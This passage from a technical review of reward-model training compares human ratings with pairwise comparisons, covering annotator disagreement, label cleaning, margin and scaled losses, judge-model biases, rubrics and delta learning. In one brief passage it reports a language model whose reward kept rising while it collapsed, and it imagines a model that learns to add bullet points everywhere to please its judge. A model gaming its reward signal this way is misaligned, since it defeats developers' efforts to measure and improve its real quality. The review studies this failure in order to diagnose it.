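Most of these conflicts were mild. In 45% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a preference. The formats produced opposite preferences in only 14%. Ratings produced ties in 41% of pairs, compared with 31% for direct comparisons.

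It is also unclear how much of the conflict between ratings and comparisons comes from the format. In a separate check of comparisons alone, Bansal and colleagues found that one annotator agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, counting half credit when only one side called a tie. Ratings and comparisons, scored the same way, agreed 63% of the time, so changing the format caused about as much conflict as changing the annotator.

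Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had the same experts both rate items and compare them in pairs, but the items were images. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting judged 150 works, with five specialists for each of three types. Each specialist rated 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on composition, coloration and three other qualities. After two days' rest, they compared 612 pairs of the same paintings on the same qualities.

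The experts agreed more when they compared paintings than when they rated them. Kendall's W, which measures how similar several people's rankings are on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. But the comparison rankings used about 24 of each expert's judgments per painting, while the rating rankings used only one. For a fairer test, Zhao and colleagues converted the ratings into choices on the same 612 pairs. Fleiss' kappa, another measure of agreement, was 0.373 for the direct comparisons and 0.306 for the converted ratings. Familiarity may explain some of this smaller advantage, since the experts had already studied and rated every painting before comparing them.

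Some experts also appear to be much stricter than others. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, even though they could consult reference paintings for each score. The share of 1s and 5s in an expert's ratings ranged from 10% to 81%. Part of this spread may come from the paintings, because each group of five experts rated a different set.

The comparisons took about 108 hours in total and the ratings about 7. Dividing by the number of judgments gives

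$$\frac{108 \times 3600}{45{,}900} \approx 8.5 \text{ seconds per comparison}, \qquad \frac{7 \times 3600}{3{,}750} \approx 6.7 \text{ seconds per rating}$$

Each comparison took about a quarter longer than a rating. The comparisons took 15 times as long in total, mainly because there were 12 times as many of them.

Which format takes less time therefore depends on the task. To order 50 paintings, one expert needed about 7 hours of comparisons or 28 minutes of ratings. Three experts' averaged ratings, which took about 84 minutes in total, had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from all five experts' ratings. One expert's comparisons had a correlation of 0.86 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons. Fewer comparisons might also have been enough, since in a trial with a model's judgments the ranking had largely settled well before 612 pairs.

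When a prompt has only two responses, annotators can produce a preference pair with one comparison or two ratings. At the speeds measured here, the comparison would take 8.5 seconds and the two ratings 13.4 seconds in total. The simulations that favored mixing the formats were run with a comparison taking two to eight times as long as a rating, but for these paintings the ratio was only 1.3. The ratio is probably higher for long responses, since annotators must read two texts to compare them but can take in two images at a glance.

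### Choosing a translation or marking its errors

*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) compares the translation industry's method of marking errors with two side-by-side formats. In one, professional translators marked errors in two translations shown together. In the other, they only said which translation was better and whether it was much better. The same three translators judged each text in every format.

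The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, based on which translation each person favored, and the share of ties.

| Format | Alpha, Chinese to English | Alpha, English to German | Ties in the two language pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking errors in one translation at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 | 7% and 7% |
| Marking errors side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 | 17% and 12% |
| Choosing the better translation | 0.24 | 0.24 | 19% and 16% |

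Translators agreed only slightly more when choosing between two translations than when marking errors in one translation at a time, but Song and colleagues estimate that choosing cost about a third less. Agreement was higher when translators marked errors in two translations side by side, especially for German. They were also more consistent in marking errors that appeared in both translations. For Chinese to English, they marked the same words in both 68% of the time, compared with 27% when they saw the translations separately. The researchers suggest that marking errors makes the decision clearer, whereas choosing without marking errors requires people to weigh accuracy and style at once.

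Translators marked single translations in 2023 and did the side-by-side work in 2024, which weakens the comparison. Still, the results show that placing responses next to each other does not guarantee much more agreement. Comparisons had a larger advantage with the paintings, where people judged one quality at a time in both formats.

### Why annotators disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets with several judgments per pair of responses. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the responses in each pair, and in HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated each response from 1 to 5. Agreement was low in both. Using a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, it was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. Annotators favored different responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, excluding pairs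 that received only slight preferences and ties.

Three of the researchers examined 50 of these split pairs from each dataset and recorded the likely causes. A pair could have several.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt allows different interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
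| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Different ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

One prompt read "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One response described the server in the first person, while the other imitated its command line. Both are reasonable readings of the prompt, so annotators might still disagree even if they were more careful. When a response contains an error, annotators may instead disagree because some of them missed it.

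Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences, not mistakes. The evidence for this is limited. They left out pairs with only slight preferences, which excluded many of the judgments most likely to be noise. They also inferred the causes of disagreement from the responses. Two responses often differ in length, so length can look like the cause even when an annotator was careless. The researchers' agreement with each other on the causes was moderate, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

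### Noise to filter or information to keep

Many developers treat disagreement between annotators as noise. They take a majority vote, drop disputed pairs (as HelpSteer2 did), or exclude annotators who often differ from the rest. Zhang and colleagues object that this hides real differences between people. They found that ordinary reward models often strongly favored one response even when annotators were split, so training a language model on those scores would serve one group's preferences. Their alternative learns from every judgment and predicts a range of scores for each response. It was better at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones, scoring 0.16 higher on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

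Filtering can fail even if the disagreement is noise. Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence judgments improved the reward model less than confident ones, but leaving them out made it worse. Excluding annotators who often disagreed with the researchers did not help either. These results fit the theory that close pairs are informative in large numbers even when each label is unreliable. When testing a reward model, however, an unreliable label can make a correct prediction count as wrong. The team kept only the more confident judgments for testing.

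Asking people to judge the same pair twice can help separate noise from lasting differences between people. In the paintings study, experts who saw a pair again after at least ten other pairs gave the same answer 78% to 93% of the time. Two different experts agreed only about 63% to 70% of the time, estimated from how often four or all five experts gave the same answer. The gap suggests that some of the disagreement came from lasting differences, although experts may have remembered their earlier answers. Researchers cannot run this check on preference datasets with one judgment per pair.

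OpenAI's researchers agreed on about 95% of summary comparisons after discussing them, compared with 65% to 80% without discussion. They may have pointed out errors to each other, agreed on how to weigh accuracy against coverage, or given way. Ziegler and colleagues suggested changing the task instead, so that annotators describe a problem with a summary or propose a correction. Two people who disagree about which flaw matters most might still accept that each had found a real one.

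## Training experiments that compare rankings with ratings

For InstructGPT, OpenAI had annotators rank four to nine responses to each prompt, which produced comparisons faster than showing two at a time. A ranking of nine yields 36 preference pairs, and each response appears in eight of them. The team first shuffled the pairs from all rankings into one dataset. Because the same responses recurred in different pairs, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, fitting the training examples at the expense of accuracy on new ones.

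The team kept all pairs from one ranking in the same training batch, the group of examples used for a single update of the model. The reward model scores the nine responses once, and training uses those scores for all 36 pairs. This saved computation, ended the overfitting and made the reward model much more accurate on new comparisons. The loss averages over the pairs in each ranking, so a ranking of nine responses counts no more than a ranking of four, although it contains more information.

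Annotators also rated the overall quality of responses from 1 to 7, but OpenAI trained the reward model on the rankings alone. The project therefore doesn't show whether ratings would have worked as well.

### The same responses, rated and compared

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *HelpSteer2-Preference* by collecting both ratings and preferences for the same prompts and responses. The researchers, most of them at NVIDIA, hired annotators through Scale AI. Each annotator saw a prompt with two responses and rated each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The annotator then marked one response as slightly better, better or much better than the other, or marked neither as valid. The researchers did not allow ties because they wanted annotators to look closely at small differences. Three to five annotators judged each pair.

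The guidelines linked preference strength to the kind of difference between responses. "Slightly better" was for responses that were equally correct and followed the instructions equally well. "Much better" applied when only one response was correct, so the correct explanation of stale bread would count as much better than the wrong one, no matter how useful the advice that came with the latter.

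Preferences correlated strongly (0.90) with the difference in helpfulness ratings, although the same people gave both in one sitting and may have tried to be consistent. When two responses had equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs. Some of these preferences may come from the guidelines, which told annotators to choose the shorter response if everything else was equal.

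### What the cleaning removes

The researchers coded each preference from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no 0. To clean the labels, they kept the three closest to each other for each pair, then dropped the pair if those three spanned more than 2 points or their average rounded to 0.

| Labels | Three closest | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| −3, 1, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 2 | Average 1.3: kept, second response slightly better |
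| −3, −1, 2, 3 | −1, 2, 3 | Span of 4: dropped |
| −1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | Average −0.3: dropped |

The second step removed 10% of pairs and the third removed 22% of the rest, leaving 7,118 pairs. Kappa, again weighted by the size of each disagreement, rose from 0.489 for the raw labels to 0.843 after the second step and 0.878 after the third.

Most of this rise is weak evidence of how well the annotators agreed. If three people chose among the six preferences at random, a quarter of their pairs would pass both filters because the labels happened to fall on the same side, and kappa for those pairs would be about 0.8. The raw figure of 0.489 is the better measure of agreement. About 70% of the real pairs passed the filters, which is more reassuring than the rise in kappa.

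Cleaning the data improved the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. Accuracy is the share of prompts for which the model scores the chosen response higher, averaged over four categories. The best version without further adjustments reached 93.7%. Accuracy fell to 92.7% when Wang and colleagues left in the pairs with widely spread labels, and to 92.3% when they also used every label instead of the closest three.

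However, RewardBench consists largely of pairs with a clear winner, such as correct and incorrect solutions to a math problem, so it can't measure what a model loses when it is trained without contested pairs. Zhang and colleagues attribute the disagreement over such pairs mostly to real differences between people. The experiments also didn't test the third step. Near-ties were the larger group, and in OpenAI's summarization project, leaving out low-confidence judgments made the reward model worse.

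### Three ways to use preference strength

The plain Bradley-Terry loss ignores how much better the chosen response is. Let $d$ be the chosen response's lead in score over the rejected one, and let $m$ be the preference strength, from 1 for slightly better to 3 for much better. The researchers compared three losses:

$$\text{plain: } -\log\sigma(d) \qquad \text{margin: } -\log\sigma(d-m) \qquad \text{scaled: } -m\log\sigma(d)$$

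The margin loss, which Meta introduced with Llama 2, requires a larger lead in score when the preference is stronger. The scaled loss, which is new in this experiment, has the same effect as repeating a pair $m$ times in the data. The table gives the loss for a pair labeled "much better" ($m=3$), with the slope of the loss in parentheses. The slope determines how strongly training corrects the scores.

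| Lead of the chosen response | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 (0.05) | 0.69 (0.50) | 0.15 (0.14) |
| 1 | 0.31 (0.27) | 2.13 (0.88) | 0.94 (0.81) |
| −3 | 3.05 (0.95) | 6.00 (1.00) | 9.15 (2.86) |

The margin loss keeps adjusting the reward model on a pair it already ranks correctly by 3 points, but it corrects a severe mistake only slightly more than the plain loss does. The scaled loss triples the correction for the severe mistake and makes almost no adjustment for the correctly ranked pair.

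The difference matters when preferences conflict. Suppose the responses in three pairs differ only in whether they use bullet points. Annotators slightly prefer bullet points in two pairs and much prefer their absence in the third. Under the plain loss, the best-fitting model adds 0.69 points for bullet points, because annotators prefer them in two of the three pairs. Under the margin loss, it adds about 1.04. Only under the scaled loss does it subtract points, by 0.41, because the strong preference has a weight of three and each slight one has a weight of one. The scaled loss partly addresses Whitfill and Slocum's objection to plain choices, but it fixes the ratio between strong and slight preferences at three to one, and the real ratio could be far larger.

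### Accuracy after training on each format

All the reward models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. For ratings, the model learned to predict the rating itself by minimizing the squared error.

| Training data and loss | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ratings of all five qualities | 92.4% |
| Ratings of helpfulness | 93.0% |
| Comparisons, plain loss | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, margin loss | 91.5% |
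| Comparisons, scaled loss | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons with scaled loss | 93.7% |
| The same, with extrapolated weights | 94.1% |

Helpfulness ratings and scaled comparisons are effectively tied. With this many test items, a score near 93% has a standard error of about half a point. Wang and colleagues also tried several learning rates and reported whichever saved version did best on RewardBench, which makes small gaps even less meaningful. The data were not perfectly matched either, since the ratings covered about 10,000 prompts and the comparisons used for training covered only 6,766. They conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information in it, including preference strength.

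Training on ratings first and comparisons second did better than either alone. To check whether the gain came only from the extra training, the researchers replaced the comparisons with pairs derived from the ratings. Accuracy was then 92.9%, no better than with ratings alone, so the direct comparisons did contain information that the ratings lacked. Training in the reverse order reached only 92.2%. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch of scales, because the comparison model's scores ran from about −35 to 5, while the ratings used in training ran from 0 to 4.

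The final 0.4 points came from extrapolation, which pushes the model's weights further in the direction the second stage moved them. Even the gain from 93.0% to 93.7% may be partly due to overlap between the training data and RewardBench. Forty-two training prompts shared a run of seven words with RewardBench prompts, and without them the combined model scored 93.3%. The model trained on ratings alone was also trained on those prompts, so its score might fall without them too.

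### Why written justifications did worse

Annotators also explained each preference in about 100 words. The researchers trained a model to read both responses, write a similar explanation and then name the winner. It reached 88.1%, well below the models that output a score. A version that named the winner without writing an explanation reached 90.0%.

These figures suggest that judging two responses together and writing a justification each lowered the score. The model that only named a winner scored 1.5 points below the one trained with the plain loss, which uses the same information. Wang and colleagues suspect that judging two responses together is harder to learn than scoring each one. Writing the justification lowered the score by another 1.9 points. Training rewarded the model for imitating every word annotators wrote, and only a few of those words gave the verdict. The justifications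 were also free in form, and nearly half did not contain the word "because". The model did better with more than one justification per pair than with a single one (88.1% against 86.1%), so a larger or more structured collection might have changed the result.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) made better use of written reasons by using reinforcement learning to train judge models that explain their choices. A judge model earned a reward only if it picked the right response and its explanation matched a reference. The wording could differ from the reference as long as the explanation identified the difference that mattered between the responses. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references, drawing on human reviews where these existed. On the newer benchmark RewardBench 2, a judge model with 14 billion parameters scored 92.0%, compared with 88.1% when the reward depended only on the choice.

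### Later protocols

NVIDIA's next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, kept the seven options and the cleaning but changed the annotators. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40,476 comparisons, more than four times as many as before, from over 6,400 people across 77 countries and regions. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science questions, work experience in software to judge code, and fluency in the language to judge responses in the 13 languages other than English. The prompts and responses came from a companion dataset of written feedback and edits.

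Kappa after cleaning was 0.890, but preference strength varied with the company that supplied the annotators. Scale AI's annotators most often called one response "better", while those from the translation company Translated were more hedged, with average ratings clustered around 0. The researchers suggest that Scale AI may train people to give stronger judgments, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the responses closer in quality. If the first explanation is right, the scaled loss gives Scale AI's pairs unjustified extra weight.

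Some companies now use ratings and comparisons to assess different qualities. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI search product on the Chinese platform RedNote. Annotators first score each answer separately on fixed requirements such as factual grounding, safety and format. They then compare answers side by side, which mainly captures qualities such as usefulness and conciseness. This division fits the theory, since only the separate scores can show that both answers are unacceptable.

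To guard against annotators who trust the automatic scoring too much, one group works without seeing its reasoning and another group sees it. Senior experts settle the cases in which the groups differ. The team uses the results to calibrate judge models, which score answers during training along with some simple programs. The reward multiplies two parts:

$$R = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{s_i + 0.01}{1.01}\right)^{1/k} \times U$$

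Each $s_i$ is the score on one of $k$ requirements, from 0 to 1, and $U$ is a weighted average of the other qualities. With nine requirements, an answer that completely fails one and meets the rest keeps 60% of its reward, even though the team calls the requirements non-negotiable. An excellent answer with one invented fact can therefore get a higher reward than a mediocre answer with none.

The full system picked the answer that experts preferred in 86.5% of test pairs, compared with 70.9% for a judge model trained to give reasons and then a score. But Wu and colleagues did not test the system without the separate scores or without the comparisons, so the result doesn't isolate the benefit of collecting both.

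### Does an accurate reward model produce a better tuned model?

Nearly all of these results measure the reward model, but developers want a better language model. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the difference between the two models' performance the "proxy gap". One cause, according to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), is that benchmarks contain responses from many models, whereas in reinforcement learning the reward model scores only responses from the model being tuned.

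How much a reward model's accuracy matters depends on how the model is used. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 16 responses to each prompt and had each of 113 reward models pick the best. Accuracy on the benchmark correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the picks. The researchers then used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. Very inaccurate ones gave poor results, but all those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similar language models. Some top-scoring reward models did much worse when they were built from a different model than the one being tuned. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient.

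NVIDIA's researchers found a reversal when they used three reward models to tune Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The untuned model scored 62.4 on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user queries on which a judge model compares responses with those of a reference model.

| Training data of the reward model | Accuracy on RM-Bench | Accuracy on JudgeBench | Tuned model on Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, multilingual part | 82.4% | 69.4% | 69.8 |
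| HelpSteer3, English part | 79.9% | 73.7% | 87.0 |
| HelpSteer2 ratings and comparisons | 70.7% | 66.9% | 80.7 |

The reward model with the best result on RM-Bench led to the weakest tuned model. Length may be part of the reason. When the wrong response was the longer one, the English reward model's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 59.8%, while the multilingual one's fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. RM-Bench penalizes reward models for favoring long responses, but the judge model in Arena Hard, the benchmark for tuned models, may favor them too. If so, Arena Hard is the misleading benchmark. Wang and colleagues also tuned each model on prompts from its reward model's own training data, so the prompts differed. *EnGRICH* (2026) avoids this problem by using the same HelpSteer3 prompts and settings for every reward model it compares.

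In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 13 reward models and four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement from tuning stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They used another reward model in place of human judgment, but the results were similar when a GPT model judged the responses.

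Their theory explains why some errors do no harm. Reinforcement learning makes a response more likely roughly when its score is above the language model's current average. If a reward model ranks two bad responses in the wrong order but scores both below average, neither becomes more common. Other errors can even help, as in a simulation where the best response was worth 1, a more common mediocre one 0.8 and the rest −1. With correct scores, the language model learned to give the mediocre response and was slow to move away from it. When the reward model wrongly scored that response −1, the language model learned to give the best one directly. Accuracy penalizes both kinds of error. Shang and colleagues adjusted the measure to ignore errors that are probably harmless, and it usually predicted results better, though still weakly.

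A reward model can also choose the better response for the wrong reasons. Lai and colleagues compared two judge models whose accuracy differed by less than a point on each of three benchmarks. A language model tuned with the first kept improving, while one tuned with the second collapsed even though its reward kept rising. On HelpSteer3 pairs, the second judge model's explanation failed to match the reference in 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for the first. A judge model that picks the kinder response because it has bullet points will look accurate until the language model learns to add bullet points everywhere. This is only one pair of judge models, but it shows that benchmark accuracy can miss differences that matter in tuning.

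The training method can matter more than any of these differences. Using the same HelpSteer2 reward model, Wang and colleagues reached 58.6 on Arena Hard with PPO and 85.0 with REINFORCE, both reinforcement learning algorithms. When they used the comparisons for DPO, the plain, margin and scaled losses gave scores of 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, so the scaled loss had almost none of the advantage it showed on RewardBench.

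A gap of 0.3 points on RewardBench therefore can't show whether ratings or comparisons produce better language models. The most direct evidence is another DPO experiment by the same team, which compared training on the comparisons with training on pairs derived from the helpfulness ratings. The comparisons produced a better model on Arena Hard (52.8 against 47.7) and on AlpacaEval, a test with simpler prompts (40.4 against 32.6). This favors collecting comparisons for DPO, which can't use ratings without converting them. But the untuned model scored 55.7 on Arena Hard, so neither dataset improved it on that test.

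## Training experiments with judgments made by models

Many open preference datasets published since 2023 contain no human judgments. A judge model compares or rates the responses instead, but in some recent datasets nothing judges individual responses.

### How a judge model labels a pair

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, describe a typical procedure. The judge model receives instructions, sometimes followed by a few worked examples, and then the prompt, two numbered responses and a closing line such as "Preferred Response=". The instructions may simply ask which response is better, or may give the detailed criteria that human annotators would receive.

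The researchers read the probabilities the judge model gives to "1" and "2" as the next word, rather than recording only its answer, and rescale them to sum to one. Suppose the judge model sees the two responses about bread, with A first, and gives "1" a probability of 0.36 and "2" a probability of 0.44. B's share is then $0.44/0.80 = 0.55$.

Judge models often favor a response because of where it appears, and Lee and colleagues found this position bias especially common in smaller models. They therefore query the judge twice, reversing the order the second time, and average the results. If B's share is 0.55 when B comes second and 0.85 when B comes first, the average is 0.70. A judge that gives 0.70 to whichever response comes first would average 0.50 for each, which correctly shows no preference between them.

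Averaging does not remove every effect of position, because it can still understate the difference between two responses. Suppose B leads by one point on the Bradley-Terry scale and the first position is worth two points. B's share is 0.95 when it comes first and 0.27 when it comes second, for an average of 0.61. That average correctly favors B, but without position bias B's share would be 0.73.

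The result is a soft label, a probability instead of a plain choice. If $q$ is B's share and $d$ is B's lead in the reward model's scores, training minimizes

$$-q \log \sigma(d) - (1-q)\log \sigma(-d)$$

With $q = 0.70$, the loss is lowest when B leads by 0.85 points. With a plain choice, widening the lead always lowers the loss, even if the judge model gave the two responses nearly equal probabilities.

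Lee and colleagues also had the judge model write out its reasoning, then added that text to the prompt before asking for its choice. This consistently improved agreement with human choices. Detailed instructions and worked examples helped only on some tasks.

### The 2023 comparison with human feedback

Lee and colleagues trained one reward model on human choices and another on labels from PaLM 2 Large, a Google model. They used each to tune a much smaller version of PaLM 2 with reinforcement learning, and people evaluated the results.

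| Task and measure | Tuned on human labels | Tuned on model labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: responses rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

In direct comparisons, people preferred the model tuned on model labels to the one tuned on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue, so neither source of labels was clearly better. Even when the judge model was the same size as the model being tuned, people preferred the tuned model's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time. By one estimate, labeling with a model cost less than a tenth as much as human annotation.

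These tasks were fairly easy to judge, and the human labels came from existing datasets, so a team with better-supervised annotators might have found an advantage for people. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap between judge models and people on a harder task, comparing long research reports written by AI systems. GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, agreed with the majority of experts only 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

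### UltraFeedback and its successors

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, built a much larger and more varied dataset. For each of 63,967 prompts, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17 and collected a response from each. GPT-4 then rated every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It rated all four responses together, using a written description of each score, and gave a reason for each rating. The average of the four ratings is a response's overall score, and any two responses to the same prompt with different scores can form a preference pair, which yields 340,025 pairs.

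A reward model trained only on these pairs agreed with human choices 66.8% of the time, averaged over four datasets. Adding human-labeled data raised this to 71.0%. Cui and colleagues also tried replacing the four ratings with a single overall rating, which GPT-4 gave to each response separately. Agreement barely changed on three of the datasets but fell from 65.2% to 62.0% on the fourth, the only one whose data was not used in training. Because the experiment changed two things, the benefit of the original method could come from rating separate criteria or from showing GPT-4 the responses together.

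Developers of later open models adopted the pipeline. The developers of Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, had GPT-4o rate responses from many strong models, then paired the highest-rated response to each prompt with a lower-rated one. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) estimates that these ratings cost about $10,000 for 271,000 prompts, or about 4 cents per prompt.

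*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, describes updating the pipeline with a newer judge model and newer models to write the responses. The resulting pairs were no better than the team's older data. The developers suspected that all the responses were now so good that the chosen and rejected ones hardly differed. They therefore included responses from weak models in every set and always used the lowest-scoring response as the rejected one. Average performance on nine benchmarks rose from 55.4 to 57.4.

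### Judges that favor text like their own

Judge models may also favor text that resembles their own. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that similarity between the judge model and the model that wrote a response can sway the judgment. UltraFeedback is exposed to this bias because GPT-4 was both the judge and one of the 17 models that wrote responses. Four models were drawn for each prompt, so GPT-4 would have rated its own response on about a quarter of the prompts.

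Swapping the order of the responses cannot correct a judge model's bias toward responses from related models, because each response still comes from the same model. Asking the same judge model again doesn't help either, because the bias recurs. A developer can exclude models related to the judge from generating the responses, or compare the judge's choices with human choices separately for each model that generates them. The second check can reveal that a judge model agrees well with people overall but overrates one family of models.

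### Judging against written criteria

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good response, usually with a weight for each. Lambert describes rubrics as a recent extension of judge models, which developers first used to replace human preference labels. The judge model scores a response on each criterion, and a weighted average gives the total:

$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $v_k$ is the response's score on it, from 0 to 1. Suppose a rubric for the bread question gives a weight of 5 to the correct cause, 3 to practical advice and 1 to avoiding repetition. Response A, which meets only the advice criterion, scores $3/9 = 0.33$. Response B, which meets only the other two, scores $6/9 = 0.67$. If advice had a weight of 7, A would score higher, with $7/13$ to B's $6/13$. A rubric makes the reasons for a judgment visible, but someone still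 has to choose the criteria and weights.

Experts can write a good rubric for each prompt, but this is slow. Lv and colleagues instead used human comparisons to train a model that writes rubrics. They generated research questions, produced several reports on each and kept the best two. Three experts, from a group of sixteen with at least a master's degree, judged each of the 5,651 pairs. The rubric writer, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, proposed several rubrics for each question. It earned a reward of +1 if scoring with a rubric gave the experts' preferred report the higher score and −1 otherwise. A judge model also rated the rubric itself for coherence and coverage, and rubrics in an unusable format lost a point.

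| Method | Agreement with the experts' majority |
|---|---|
| One general rubric for all questions | 48.8% |
| GPT-5 compares the reports directly | 59.9% |
| GPT-5 writes a rubric for each question | 60.8% |
| Trained rubric writer, judge model's reward only | 61.5% |
| Trained rubric writer, human comparisons only | 64.8% |
| Trained rubric writer, both rewards | 65.7% |

With about 565 test pairs, the difference between the last two rows could easily be chance. The advantage over untrained rubrics is more substantial. Lv and colleagues treat the experts' 71.4% agreement with each other as a practical ceiling, but that figure is probably too low because the correct answers are majority votes. As in OpenAI's summarization project, one person would agree with a majority of three more often than with another individual. Here, that agreement would be about 78% if the experts' errors are independent.

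The trained rubrics also worked better than the other rubrics as a source of rewards for tuning a research system. On a benchmark of 100 research questions, they raised the system's score from 41.8 to 49.3, compared with 42.9 for the general rubric and 43.4 for rubrics from GPT-5. Judge models graded this benchmark too, so the gains may partly reflect qualities that such models tend to score highly.

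### Dividing the work between people and models

People are most useful for pairs that a judge model gets wrong. Suppose a developer has 1,000 pairs, 800 easy and 200 hard. People correctly label 90% of the easy pairs and 80% of the hard ones. A judge model also correctly labels 90% of the easy pairs, but only 55% of the hard ones. A human label costs $1 and a model label costs 10 cents.

| Who labels | Correct labels | Cost |
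|---|---|---|
| Judge model only | 830 | $100 |
| People only | 880 | $1,000 |
| People for hard pairs, judge model for the rest | 880 | $280 |

Each human label on a hard pair raises the expected number of correct labels by 0.25, while each one on an easy pair adds nothing. Identifying the hard pairs is difficult. A soft label close to 0.5 is one sign that a pair is hard for the judge model, but this sign is missing when a bias makes the model confidently pick the wrong response. Collecting human labels on a random sample of pairs can reveal such mistakes.

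Simply combining human and model labels may not help. Lee and colleagues found that training on both was no better than training on human labels alone, although they thought other ways of combining them might work. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes a method that treats model labels as abundant but biased measurements and uses a limited number of human labels to recover people's preferences. *Towards Comprehensive Preference Data Collection for Reward Modeling* proposes using a filter to remove unsuitable responses before people see the rest.

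Lv and colleagues' method also gets more use out of human labels, because the trained rubric writer can handle new questions without further annotation. Its training set contained roughly 13,600 individual judgments, and adding them to the judge model's reward raised accuracy from 61.5% to 65.7%. That is only about 0.3 points per thousand judgments, but the gain applies to every later question of the same kind.

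### Pairs from a stronger and a weaker model

Geng and colleagues removed the judge. In their method, delta learning, a larger model writes every chosen response and a smaller model from the same family writes every rejected one. The smaller model's response will be better in some pairs, but the larger model's responses are better on average. The researchers hypothesize that a language model can learn from this difference, or delta, even if both responses are worse than those it already writes.

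The first experiment measured the number of bold headings in a response, which is easy to count. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used an average of 5.9. Training it to imitate responses with three headings reduced this to 4.4. But when DPO trained it to prefer responses with three headings over responses with two, the average rose to 81, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the pairs reduced the average to 1.1, while pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged, so the model had learned from the pairs whether to use more or fewer headings, not how many to use.

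For the main experiment, Geng and colleagues started from a Tülu 3 model with 8 billion parameters that had not yet had preference training. They kept the original prompts but took all responses from small models. The table shows average scores on 11 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and following instructions.

| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 |
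| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters over 0.5 billion | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion over 1 billion | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion over 1.5 billion | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs, rated by GPT-4o | 63.0 |

The best of these pairs matched the original data, although the model that wrote the chosen responses scored only 57.5. Generating the responses took about 6% of the original computation. The recipe also matched judged data on another model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 (55.0 against 54.8).

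Geng and colleagues then had GPT-4o relabel the best set of pairs. Its labels matched the model-size rule on 80.5% of them, and training on its labels gave nearly the same average score, 62.9. Because both sets contained the same responses, this experiment isolates the effect of the labels. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote responses about 200 characters longer on one benchmark, which the researchers attribute to judge models' tendency to favor longer responses.

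### When the gains level off

To see how large the difference in quality between chosen and rejected responses must be, the researchers built 21 datasets, one from each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models. GPT-4o rated a sample of each model's responses from 1 to 5. Performance after tuning rose with the average difference in ratings until it reached about 0.55 points, then leveled off. The quality of the chosen responses mattered little once the model that wrote them was about as good as the model being tuned.

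A positive gap did not always improve the model. The model got worse when it was tuned on responses from the largest Qwen model, with 72 billion parameters, paired with responses from the 32-billion or 14-billion version. DPO had lowered the probability of both responses. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when even the rejected response is much better than what the model can write, because training then discourages good behavior.

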